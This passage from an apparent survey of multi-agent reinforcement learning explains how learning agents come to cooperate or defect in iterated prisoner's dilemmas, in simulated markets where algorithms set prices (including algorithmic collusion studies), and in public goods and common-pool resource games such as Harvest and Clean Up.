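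But win-stay, lose-shift punishes mildly, so it needs patient players and a small temptation to defect. A player who defects once against it gets the temptation payoff r_DC, then the mutual-defection payoff r_DD, and then cooperation resumes. A player who keeps cooperating gets r_CC in both of those rounds. Cooperating is therefore better if

r_CC + γ r_CC > r_DC + γ r_DD, that is, γ > (r_DC − r_CC)/(r_CC − r_DD).

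With the textbook payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. The discount factor would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so Bertrand and colleagues' result does not cover the textbook prisoner's dilemma. Even at γ = 0.9, defecting once earns 5.9 over the two rounds, while cooperating earns 5.7. Grim trigger is the only one of the three fixed points that can support cooperation in that game.

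### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Bertrand and colleagues' experiments use a much milder dilemma, in which defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.2, compared with 2 in the textbook game. With the payoff parameter g set to 1.8, each player receives 3.6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector receives 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above 0.125, and the experiments use γ = 0.6.

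The proof is easiest to follow without exploration. Both players start out defecting in every situation, just after a round of mutual defection. In the first phase, the only entry that changes is the value of defecting after mutual defection:

Q(DD, D) ← Q(DD, D) + α [2 + 0.6 Q(DD, D) − Q(DD, D)].

This entry moves towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If Q(DD, C), the estimate for cooperating in the same situation, starts above 5, the estimate for defecting eventually falls below it. For example, if the estimate for defecting starts at 7 and the one for cooperating starts at 6, this takes 17 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1. Both players then cooperate after mutual defection, which is the lose-shift strategy.

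Lose-shift players still defect after mutual cooperation, so in the second phase they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Two entries change in turn:

Q(CC, D) ← (1 − α) Q(CC, D) + α [2 + 0.6 Q(DD, C)],

Q(DD, C) ← (1 − α) Q(DD, C) + α [3.6 + 0.6 Q(CC, D)].

These values move towards 6.5 and 7.5. If Q(CC, C), the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation, started above 6.5, then Q(CC, D), the value of defecting after mutual cooperation, drops below Q(CC, C). The players then keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, which completes the change to win-stay, lose-shift.

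In the third phase, they cooperate in every round and update only one entry:

Q(CC, C) ← Q(CC, C) + α [3.6 + 0.6 Q(CC, C) − Q(CC, C)].

It rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. If it starts below 9, it never falls, so the players do not change strategy again. The number of rounds in each phase is roughly proportional to 1/α.

For these payoffs, the players learn win-stay, lose-shift only if Q(DD, C) starts between 5 and 6.5, Q(CC, C) starts between 6.5 and 9, and Q(DD, D) starts below Q(CC, C). When Bertrand and colleagues broke any of these three conditions in their simulations, the players did not reach that strategy. A table of zeros fails because Q(DD, C) is too low. The starting values have to be optimistic. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth only 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, but Q(DD, C) must start above 5.

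The result also depends heavily on self-play. Both players act from one shared table, so if they start from mutual defection and never explore, they always choose the same action. The table therefore never records the payoffs when only one player defects (3.8 for the defector and 1.8 for the cooperator). The players learn that mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, but not that defecting against a cooperator yields even more, which is what makes the game a dilemma.

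Exploration brings those payoffs back, but Bertrand and colleagues proved that the players still reach a cooperative strategy with probability as close to 1 as desired if the exploration rate and learning rate are small enough. However, they count lose-shift as cooperative, along with win-stay, lose-shift. Lose-shift players cooperate only every other round and earn an average of 2.8 instead of 3.6.

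Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of learning rate and exploration rate 100 times, for 2,000 rounds per run, with optimistic starting values. Cooperation was more frequent when both rates were lower, and no run ended in cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being a fixed point at that rate. But the limit for these payoffs is about 0.26 according to the expressions in their appendix, so the failures at 0.2 may be due more to exploratory moves disrupting the path to cooperation.

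They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. Because a network's starting value estimates are not set directly, they first trained it against a partner that acted at random. This taught it to defect but also gave it optimistic estimates, since a random partner cooperates half the time. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%, and it learned win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps. This experiment had only five runs, again with one network acting for both players.

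### When each agent has its own table

Two agents with separate Q-tables can learn different strategies, and one can exploit the other for a while. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two such Q-learners, each with one round of memory. Agents were more likely to cooperate if they weighted future rewards heavily, explored little and had a small learning rate. Random fluctuations in the learning process also helped.

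Bertrand and colleagues summarise the outcome as cooperation "most of the time". The agents keep switching between strategies, but on average they mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. This is weaker than the self-play result, in which the players settle on a strategy. A proof would have to describe how much time the agents spend in each strategy over the long run, which Bertrand and colleagues leave to future work.

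Geng and colleagues proved which strategies are stable for agents with separate tables. A pair of strategies is stable if, in every situation, each agent's prescribed action is strictly better for it than the alternative, given what its partner does. Learning then corrects small errors in the Q-values. With very little exploration, always defect is stable at every discount factor γ, grim trigger is stable if γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ > c/(b − c). Bertrand and colleagues' game corresponds to b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, which gives the same threshold of 0.125 for win-stay, lose-shift as before. Separate tables therefore don't change the condition for stable cooperation, but they do affect whether the agents reach it.

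When agents explore, grim trigger is stable only if they are not too patient. After cooperation has broken down, a very patient agent gains by abandoning grim trigger and cooperating repeatedly, because its partner may explore in the same round and restart cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 1%, grim trigger is stable only for γ between about 0.20 and 0.985. Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit on γ.

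Geng and colleagues then simulated this game 100 times with γ = 0.999, starting from tables that favoured defection. Exploration fell from 100% to 1% during training. On average, the agents moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. This γ is far above the 0.25 that win-stay, lose-shift requires here, so the simulations don't show how often less patient agents would learn this strategy.

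The agents stopped always defecting, even though that strategy is stable, and Geng and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. Their agents update the table after a batch of rounds (64 in this simulation), using the average result for each action. Larger batches make these averages less noisy, but the noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. A large enough fluctuation can move the estimates from values that lead agents to defect to values that lead them to cooperate.

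They tested this idea on a one-round stag hunt with self-play. Mutual cooperation paid 4 and mutual defection 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 2 and the cooperator got 0. Starting from defection, agents with smaller batches switched to cooperation sooner. Noise can also push agents out of cooperation, but this is much less likely here because cooperation is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the previous section's stag hunt, the hare equilibrium was risk-dominant, so noise favoured hare. Noise therefore helps cooperation only when it is less likely to push agents out of cooperation than out of defection.

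### Gradient learners in a population

Two agents that adjust their strategies by following a gradient usually fail to cooperate with each other. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that a large population can do better if some of its members learn faster than others.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, a strategy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. They call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. The strategy "always defect" has both close to 0, while tit-for-tat has p close to 1 and q close to 0. Every agent plays every other agent, then changes its p and q in the direction that most improves its own long-run average payoff against the current population.

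Whether an agent gains by cooperating depends on how strongly its partner responds. Let r = p − q be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. If the agent raises its long-run rate of cooperation by a small amount x, the partner's rate rises by rx. The agent loses cx from its own extra cooperation and gains brx from its partner's. It therefore does better by cooperating more when r is above c/b, and less when r is below c/b.

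Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with random starting strategies, b = 1 and c = 0.5. At first, too few partners responded strongly enough, so agents reduced both reciprocity and forgiveness until forgiveness was close to 0 throughout the population. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, reciprocity had also fallen too far by then, and everyone ended up defecting. When learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, some slow learners still had high reciprocity at that point. With forgiveness near 0, these agents rewarded cooperation and punished defection, so the others gained by becoming more reciprocal too.

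The population then moved to generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, here 0.5. Average payoffs came close to those of full cooperation. Two further simulations support this account by showing that the reciprocity left after forgiveness collapses matters more than the learning rates afterwards. A mixed-speed population still reached cooperation when Wolfe and Plotkin gave it equal, sufficiently low learning rates after the collapse, and an equal-speed population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates at the same stage.

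Generous tit-for-tat is only just an equilibrium, because its r is exactly c/b and a partner therefore earns the same whatever it does. Wolfe and Plotkin tested its stability by shifting random groups of agents away from it. Populations with varied learning rates returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, and those with equal learning rates did so in none of their 500.

The number of agents and the payoffs also affect the outcome. Populations of 10 agents reached cooperation in some runs but not others across much of the range tested. With 1,000 agents, the ratio of b to c and the spread of learning rates almost fully determined the outcome. A larger spread allowed cooperation at lower ratios, but at some ratios no spread was enough.

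These agents also have more information than ordinary reinforcement learners, since each one knows exactly how a small change to its strategy would affect its payoff against the whole population. Geng and colleagues simulated a population that learned which of 100 fixed strategies of this kind to use, with b = 5 and c = 1. The population moved from always defect through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then cycled from generous tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, to a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move, and back to generous tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

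In a large population, random noise can have the same effect as varied learning rates. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, agents with equal learning rates also reached a strategy close to generous tit-for-tat when small random errors disturbed their updates. Two noisy learners playing only each other still ended in mutual defection. Methods such as LOLA address this problem by having each agent anticipate how its partner will learn.

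## Simulated markets in which algorithms set prices

Firms that compete on price face a situation like the prisoner's dilemma, but with many possible prices instead of two actions. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Cooperation between the firms therefore means keeping prices high at buyers' expense. Because the buyers are not players in the game, an outcome can be Pareto-efficient for the firms and still leave society worse off.

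Most researchers simulate a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If each firm charges the most profitable price given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 a period. If they set prices as a single monopolist would, each charges about 1.93 and earns 0.337. Moving from competition to monopoly raises the firms' joint profit by 0.23 but reduces buyers' surplus (the gap between what the products are worth to them and what they pay) by 0.39, a net loss to society of 0.16.

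Cooperation between pricing algorithms sometimes lowers prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising bids. Sellers that cooperate can also bid less against each other, and for some values of the market's parameters their prices end up below the competitive level.

### The standard simulation

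Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed the simulation that many later researchers have copied. In each period, two firms simultaneously pick a price from a list of 15, which runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

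and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Under this formula, known as logit demand, the cheaper firm sells more but does not win the whole market.

If both firms charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.412 while the other's falls to 0.201. Suppose that firms respond to any cut by charging the competitive price forever. Cutting then does not pay if

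γ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4.

Calvano and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so their firms are easily patient enough for monopoly prices to be an equilibrium.

Each firm is an independent Q-learner that chooses among 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each firm's table has 3,375 entries. The exploration rate starts at 100% and falls towards zero. A run ends when neither firm's highest-valued choice has changed for any of the 225 pairs in 100,000 periods.

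The usual measure of success is the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit measure is 0 under competition and 1 under joint monopoly. Some researchers apply the same formula to prices, which gives lower figures because profit changes little near the monopoly price. For example, when two firms both charge 1.775, the formula gives 0.67 for price and 0.87 for profit.

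### What Calvano and colleagues found

Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 speeds at which exploration fades, running each combination 1,000 times. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% for the one they studied most closely. Learning was slow, with runs taking 850,000 periods on average when both parameters were in the middle of their ranges.

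Nearly all runs settled into a stable pattern. The two firms ended up charging the same constant price in 28% of runs and different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

Profit gains fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, partly because learning became harder. The table grows to about 50,000 entries with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore more, the gain rose to about 75%.

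To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period after the algorithms had finished learning. The other firm cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. For instance, when both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The firm that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both firms lowered their prices further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop is consistent with punishment but not with a mechanical return to the old price.

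Prices stayed high under many changes to the market. When one firm's costs fell to a quarter of the other's, the profit gain was still 71%, and it was at least 70% when demand varied at random. The gain fell most, to below 60%, when an extra firm entered and left at random, and fewer than 10% of those runs reached an equilibrium.

Klein (2021) studied Q-learners that take turns setting prices. Each firm keeps its price for two periods and responds only to its rival's current price. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Klein also found collusion, using a simpler, linear model of demand. Calvano and colleagues caution that having to hold a price may itself make coordination easier, whereas real pricing software can change prices very quickly. In a similar experiment in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), profits fell as the available prices became more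 closely spaced.

### Faster learning with continuous prices

If firms changed prices every hour, a million periods would take more than a century. Frick therefore tested a newer algorithm, average-reward soft actor-critic, in the same market.

The algorithm is a policy-gradient method with a critic. The policy network uses the last two prices to calculate the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its next price. Prices are therefore continuous, and experience with one price also changes the agent's behaviour at nearby prices. A bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring, though it can explore less in situations where it has found a clearly better price. The agent maximises average profit per period and does not discount the future. Frick points out that with half-hour periods, even a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink profits a year away by a factor of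 about 10⁷⁷.

Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly prices. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The average profit gain at the end was about 30%, much less than the 85% that Q-learners achieved. It was also below Frick's benchmark of 40% for uniform pricing. (Most of the allowed prices are above the competitive level, so even firms that choose among them at random earn more than competitive profits.)

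Like Calvano and colleagues, Frick forced an agent to cut its price for one period, comparing its profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the cut. The cut did not increase the agent's profit in 36% of cases (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

The abstract describes this as 36% of simulations, but the detailed results count deviations by individual agents, two per simulation, so about 72 of the 200 deviations were unprofitable. Even by this test, high prices can be mutual best responses only if neither agent in a simulation gains by deviating. That could be true of 36% of simulations only if, whenever one agent's deviation was unprofitable, the other's was too. If the two agents' results were independent, it would be true of about 13%.

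An unprofitable price cut is also weak evidence of punishment when prices are low, because a firm that already charges the competitive price cannot gain by undercutting. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of deviations were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 periods, then rose to 36%.

When cutting the price was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent or less. But these figures average the gain from a single cut over 100 periods, so a 20% gain in one period, followed by no punishment, would count as only 0.2%.

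Still, some pairs had learned to punish. In the simulations that passed the test, the rival cut its price for one period, and then the two agents repeatedly matched each other at slightly higher prices until they returned to their original prices. In one simulation that Frick examined in detail, the agents forgave small deviations but responded to large ones by moving to a stable price near the competitive level.

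With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25%, and the share passing the deviation test was 30%. With four firms, profit gains were lower, and it took about 100,000 periods for punishments to make a sizeable share of deviations unprofitable. Frick's preliminary results for firms that set prices in turn show higher profits and more frequent mutual best responses, in line with Klein's findings.

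### Other algorithms, other prices

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares three algorithms across three markets, with 20 runs for each combination. The algorithms are Q-learning with a table, its neural-network version, deep Q-networks (DQN), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The table below gives the approximate profit gains when both firms used the same algorithm.

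| Market | PPO | DQN | Q-table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Identical products, cheapest firm sells everything | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Deng and colleagues attribute DQN's lower prices to its training on random samples of past experience, which they say keeps agents from locking into a high-price pattern. They credit PPO's small, steady updates with a similar effect. But Frick's agents also learned from random samples, and some still learned to keep prices high and punish price cuts, so random sampling alone is not enough to prevent collusion.

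Results for the same algorithm also conflict, so an algorithm's name is a poor guide to the prices it will produce. Frick reports that PPO reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods in the logit market, where Deng and colleagues found almost none. Frick's PPO agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so their success did not depend on punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* reports that a version of DQN trained to maximise average profit learned to collude faster than Q-learning with a table, with only slightly lower final profits. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, also found that DQN reached high prices faster, especially with a memory of ten periods.

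Some learning rules from game theory lead to competitive prices. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), Q-learners typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, while multiplicative weights and another no-regret rule converged to the competitive price. However, the paper also proves that some no-regret learners can reach arbitrarily high prices if buyers must buy from one of the two firms.

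### How much depends on the settings

Calvano and colleagues tested a grid of 10,000 settings, so their result is unlikely to come from a lucky combination. But in every test, both firms had the same settings and explored less over time.

When Grondin and colleagues gave two Q-learners different exploration schedules, the shared gain largely disappeared. The agent that explored for longer earned more, because it could still adapt after its rival had settled. Deng and colleagues found a similar imbalance with unequal learning rates, where the faster learner charged less and earned more. Mixing types of algorithm can also reduce the shared gain. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a trained Q-learner, prices drifted towards the competitive level.

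In an analysis cited by the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Q-learners that kept exploring at a high enough rate did not collude. The survey also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

The evidence on finer price lists is mixed. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices to choose from. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 100, the price version of the index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 37% if both firms charge the same price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods regardless of the number of prices, while Calvano and colleagues trained until strategies settled, which may explain some of the difference.

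### Genuine or spurious collusion

Economists call high prices collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives firms a reason not to undercut each other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) draws the same distinction, although it uses "algorithmic collusion" for high prices whatever their cause. If prices are high only because the agents have not finished learning, the collusion is spurious, and a better learner could undo it.

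Calvano and colleagues' best evidence for genuine collusion is that the profit gain was small when collusion should be impossible. The competitive price is not on the list of prices firms can choose, and charging the next price up already gives a gain of about 12%. Firms without memory, which cannot punish, gained only slightly more than that. When γ fell to 0.35, too low for the threat of permanent competition to sustain monopoly prices, the gain dropped to 16%. Poor learning alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Across the grid of settings, harsher punishments also went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

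Other learners, however, reach high prices without being able to punish each other, for instance through the coupling between memoryless agents described in the previous section. Calvano and colleagues point out that in Waltman and Kaymak's oligopoly simulations, short-sighted agents without memory restricted output even more than agents that could punish. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised test in which agents that kept the same partner learned higher prices, even where no strategy could retaliate.

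Optimistic starting values can also raise prices. When Calvano and colleagues started every entry in the Q-tables at the same high value and switched off random exploration, their agents colluded almost perfectly. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), the same economists classified high prices from optimistic starting values as spurious but defended those from their original method as genuine. They cited the effect of the discount factor and the agents' response to forced price cuts.

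Later researchers have challenged the interpretation of this response as punishment. Grondin and colleagues forced one agent to raise its price instead of cutting it, and its rival still responded with a cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same reaction in 960 of their 1,024 pairs. Punishment seems an odd explanation here, since a price rise helps the rival. The cut could still be a punishment, though, because an equilibrium strategy can include punishment for every departure from the agreed price, including a rise.

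The return to high prices is weaker evidence than it looks. Once learning stops, each combination of current prices leads to the same next combination every time, so prices must eventually settle or cycle. In 914 of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs of algorithms, all 225 combinations led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same thing in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign that firms restart cooperation after a deviation. Even pairs of random Q-tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for trained pairs.

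Deterrence depends on whether a firm that cuts its price loses money before prices recover. A firm that cuts its price for one period usually does. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, such a cut raised profit by an average of 0.035 immediately but reduced discounted profit by 0.208 over the following periods. But a firm could also plan several moves ahead, taking its rival's reactions into account, and the best such plan raised profits by the 17.5% reported in the first section. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

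This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their runs ended in a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss from imperfect play of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier test considered only a single price change, after which the firm returned to its learned strategy. Yet Calvano and colleagues say they compared each strategy with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should also have revealed longer plans. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, but five pairs are too few to settle the question.

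In Frick's tests, 83% of the deviations that were unprofitable over one period were still unprofitable when the agent repeated the low price for five periods. None of the other one-period prices that Frick tried did better on average than the standard cut. A plan that adapts to the rival's response could still do better, as one did against the Q-learners.

An agent can find such a plan without solving the rival's strategy exactly. Deng and colleagues trained new DQN and PPO agents against Q-table agents that had stopped learning. Within 100,000 periods, the new agents were charging about 1.6, while the Q-table agents stayed at around 1.75 to 1.8. When one firm charges 1.6 and the other 1.8, the cheaper firm earns 0.363 a period, compared with 0.327 if both charge 1.8. The more expensive firm earns slightly less than it would under competition. The Q-table agents had learned to charge high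 prices together, but they did not stop a persistent rival from undercutting them.

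## Free-riding in public goods and shared resources

In simulated markets, collusion weakened as the number of firms rose from two to four. Many economic problems involve much larger groups, such as fishing fleets that share a stock of fish or towns that share a river. In these groups, a player can free-ride, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to maintain it.

### Why large groups are harder

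Incentives alone explain surprisingly little of the difficulty. Take the first section's public goods game, with its multiplier of 1.6, but with n players. A free-rider gets 26 − 16/n once, and then 10 in every later round if the others stop contributing for good, instead of 16 every round. Contributing is at least as good as free-riding if

γ ≥ (10 − 16/n)/(16 − 16/n).

This threshold stays below 0.625 for any group size. Most of the experiments below use γ = 0.99, so impatience cannot explain why their agents free-ride.

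However, the calculation assumes that everyone notices the free-rider and that they all stop contributing at once. The table shows how much the result depends on the second assumption.

| Players | Discount factor needed | Free-rider's gain per round | Free-rider's loss per round for each other player who stops | Players who must stop to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 1 of 1 |
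| 4 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6 of 9 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 9.84 | 0.16 | 62 of 99 |

In a pair, one player can make free-riding unprofitable by withholding its own contribution, but in a group of a hundred, this lowers the free-rider's payoff by only 0.16 a round. An agent that tries retaliating will see no effect unless most of the others happen to try it too.

Free-riders are also hard to identify. Players who see only the total contribution know that someone held back, but not who. If they respond by withholding their own contributions, they hurt the contributors and the free-rider equally, and other players can't tell this punishment from more free-riding.

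A fine aimed at one player avoids this problem, but imposing it usually costs the punisher something. Suppose a fine costs the punisher 1 unit and deters behaviour that would have cost five players 4 units in total, split equally. The punisher saves only 0.8 units, so each player would prefer someone else to impose the fine. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

Learning from experience is also difficult because the other players' choices obscure the effect of one's own. A contribution of 10 returns 16/n to the contributor through the pot. If each of the others contributes at random half the time, the contributor's income from the pot has a standard deviation of 8√(n − 1)/n. With four players, the return is 4 and the standard deviation about 3.5. With a hundred players, they are 0.16 and 0.8, and an agent needs about 33 times as many rounds to detect the return, but it sees the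 loss of the 10 units immediately. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add that agents with a limited view receive confusing rewards, because teammates they cannot see affect what they earn.

### From payoff tables to grid worlds

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced payoff tables with small video games played on a grid. The agents choose simple actions such as stepping forward or turning, so they have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as which to do.

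In the game Gathering, two deep Q-learners collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no reward directly. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less often when apples were plentiful.

More patient agents were more aggressive, although patience makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Removing a rival benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. The agents' networks also received only the current view of the grid, so the agents could not remember an attack and punish it afterwards.

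Larger networks made agents more aggressive too, because aiming a beam is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, hunting together was the harder skill, and larger networks made agents cooperate more. Greater learning capacity therefore does not consistently increase or reduce cooperation.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied twelve deep Q-learners in a game that later researchers call Harvest. An apple regrows with a probability of 10% per step if more than four others remain within two squares of it, 1% if one or two remain, and never if none do. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents went through three phases:

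- **Up to about episode 900:** The agents moved almost at random at first and collected many apples, because they were too clumsy to exhaust the supply.
- **Episodes 900 to 1,500:** They became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
- **After episode 1,500:** The harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

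The agents sustained the apples by excluding one another, not by learning restraint. They had a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, and as they used it more, fewer of them harvested at any one time. Without the beam, they often exhausted the apples before an episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes sustainability in Harvest to the exclusion of competitors.

Exclusion also produced inequality. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, it took over a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams and each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, even though total reward would have been highest if only five of the twelve had used it.

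In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained independent PPO agents in a version of Harvest, a game from the Melting Pot multi-agent test suite, and added one player at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing under all five random seeds. With five to seven, they quickly ate all the apples and rewards collapsed.

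Willis and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which whoever picks an apple keeps all of it while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth. The extra players also put more pressure on the same apple patches, so the experiment does not isolate dilution as the cause.

### Public goods on a lattice

Many recent studies use an abstract public goods game on a lattice, a grid where agents play only with their neighbours. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 40,000 agents this way. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, and contributes either 1 unit to every group or nothing. Each unit returns r/5 to its contributor, where r is the multiplier, so contributing to all five groups changes the agent's own payoff by r − 5.

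The agents' behaviour matched this incentive closely. Yang and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each value of the multiplier r with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees the whole grid during training. Every run ended with no contributions when r was below 5 and full contributions when it was above 5. Ordinary PPO switched at the same point, with more variation between runs. Above r = 5 the game is not a social dilemma, because contributing is the better choice for each agent whatever the others do.

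Yang and colleagues then gave agents an extra reward for each contributor in their own neighbourhood, including themselves. Full contribution now began at r = 4.4. Most of this shift occurred because the reward made the dilemma easier. With the weight the researchers chose, an agent earns an extra 0.75 directly by contributing, so contributing is profitable above r = 4.25.

Q-learners in the same comparison contributed even at low multipliers. But the share of contributors stayed below 60% even at r = 6, where each agent would gain 1 by contributing, so their cooperation at low multipliers may be another sign that they had not learned the best action.

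Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PPO-ACT*, left the rewards unchanged but trained agents at a high multiplier first and then at a lower one. These agents contributed at lower multipliers than ordinary PPO agents did. Like the optimistic starting values in the prisoner's dilemma, this training makes agents favor cooperation at the start, but the experimenter has to set it up.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to raise contributions among Q-learners, including adaptive rewards, reputation and the option to sit out the game. In most of the studies it covers, agents know only their own past actions. When Q-learners on a lattice could also see whether contributors outnumbered defectors around them, they began to cooperate at lower multipliers than agents that imitated successful neighbours.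 The option to sit out lowered the required multiplier further.

These results may depend on how the agents are arranged. In one set of prisoner's dilemma experiments that Zheng and colleagues cite, spatial structure helped cooperation only if agents both played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) found the most cooperation at a moderate neighbourhood size. Findings from a lattice may therefore not apply to a large group that shares a single pot.

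Learning can also reduce welfare when contributions are fixed. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) put 448 permanent contributors and 192 permanent free-riders on a ring of 64 patches, where they could learn only how to move. Welfare was 2,199 when agents moved randomly. When the contributors learned, they crowded around the richest patches and welfare fell to 1,759. It was 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate. Penalizing agents during training for crowding others recovered much of the loss.

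### Envy and guilt in Harvest and Clean Up

Another group of remedies changes the agents' reward functions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested one of these in groups of five agents trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. Its version of Harvest replaces the time-out beam with a fine that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

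They also introduced Clean Up, in which waste keeps building up in a river. Once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow in a separate orchard. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent cannot clean and eat at the same time, so each agent does best if the others clean. Unlike Harvest, which requires restraint, Clean Up requires an active contribution. Ordinary A3C agents did badly in both. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), several language models also learned to leave the cleaning to others in a version of Clean Up.

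Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an aversion to inequality, based on a model of human behaviour by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Agent i maximises

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents j. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The α term penalises an agent for being behind the others and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe them as simple models of envy and guilt.

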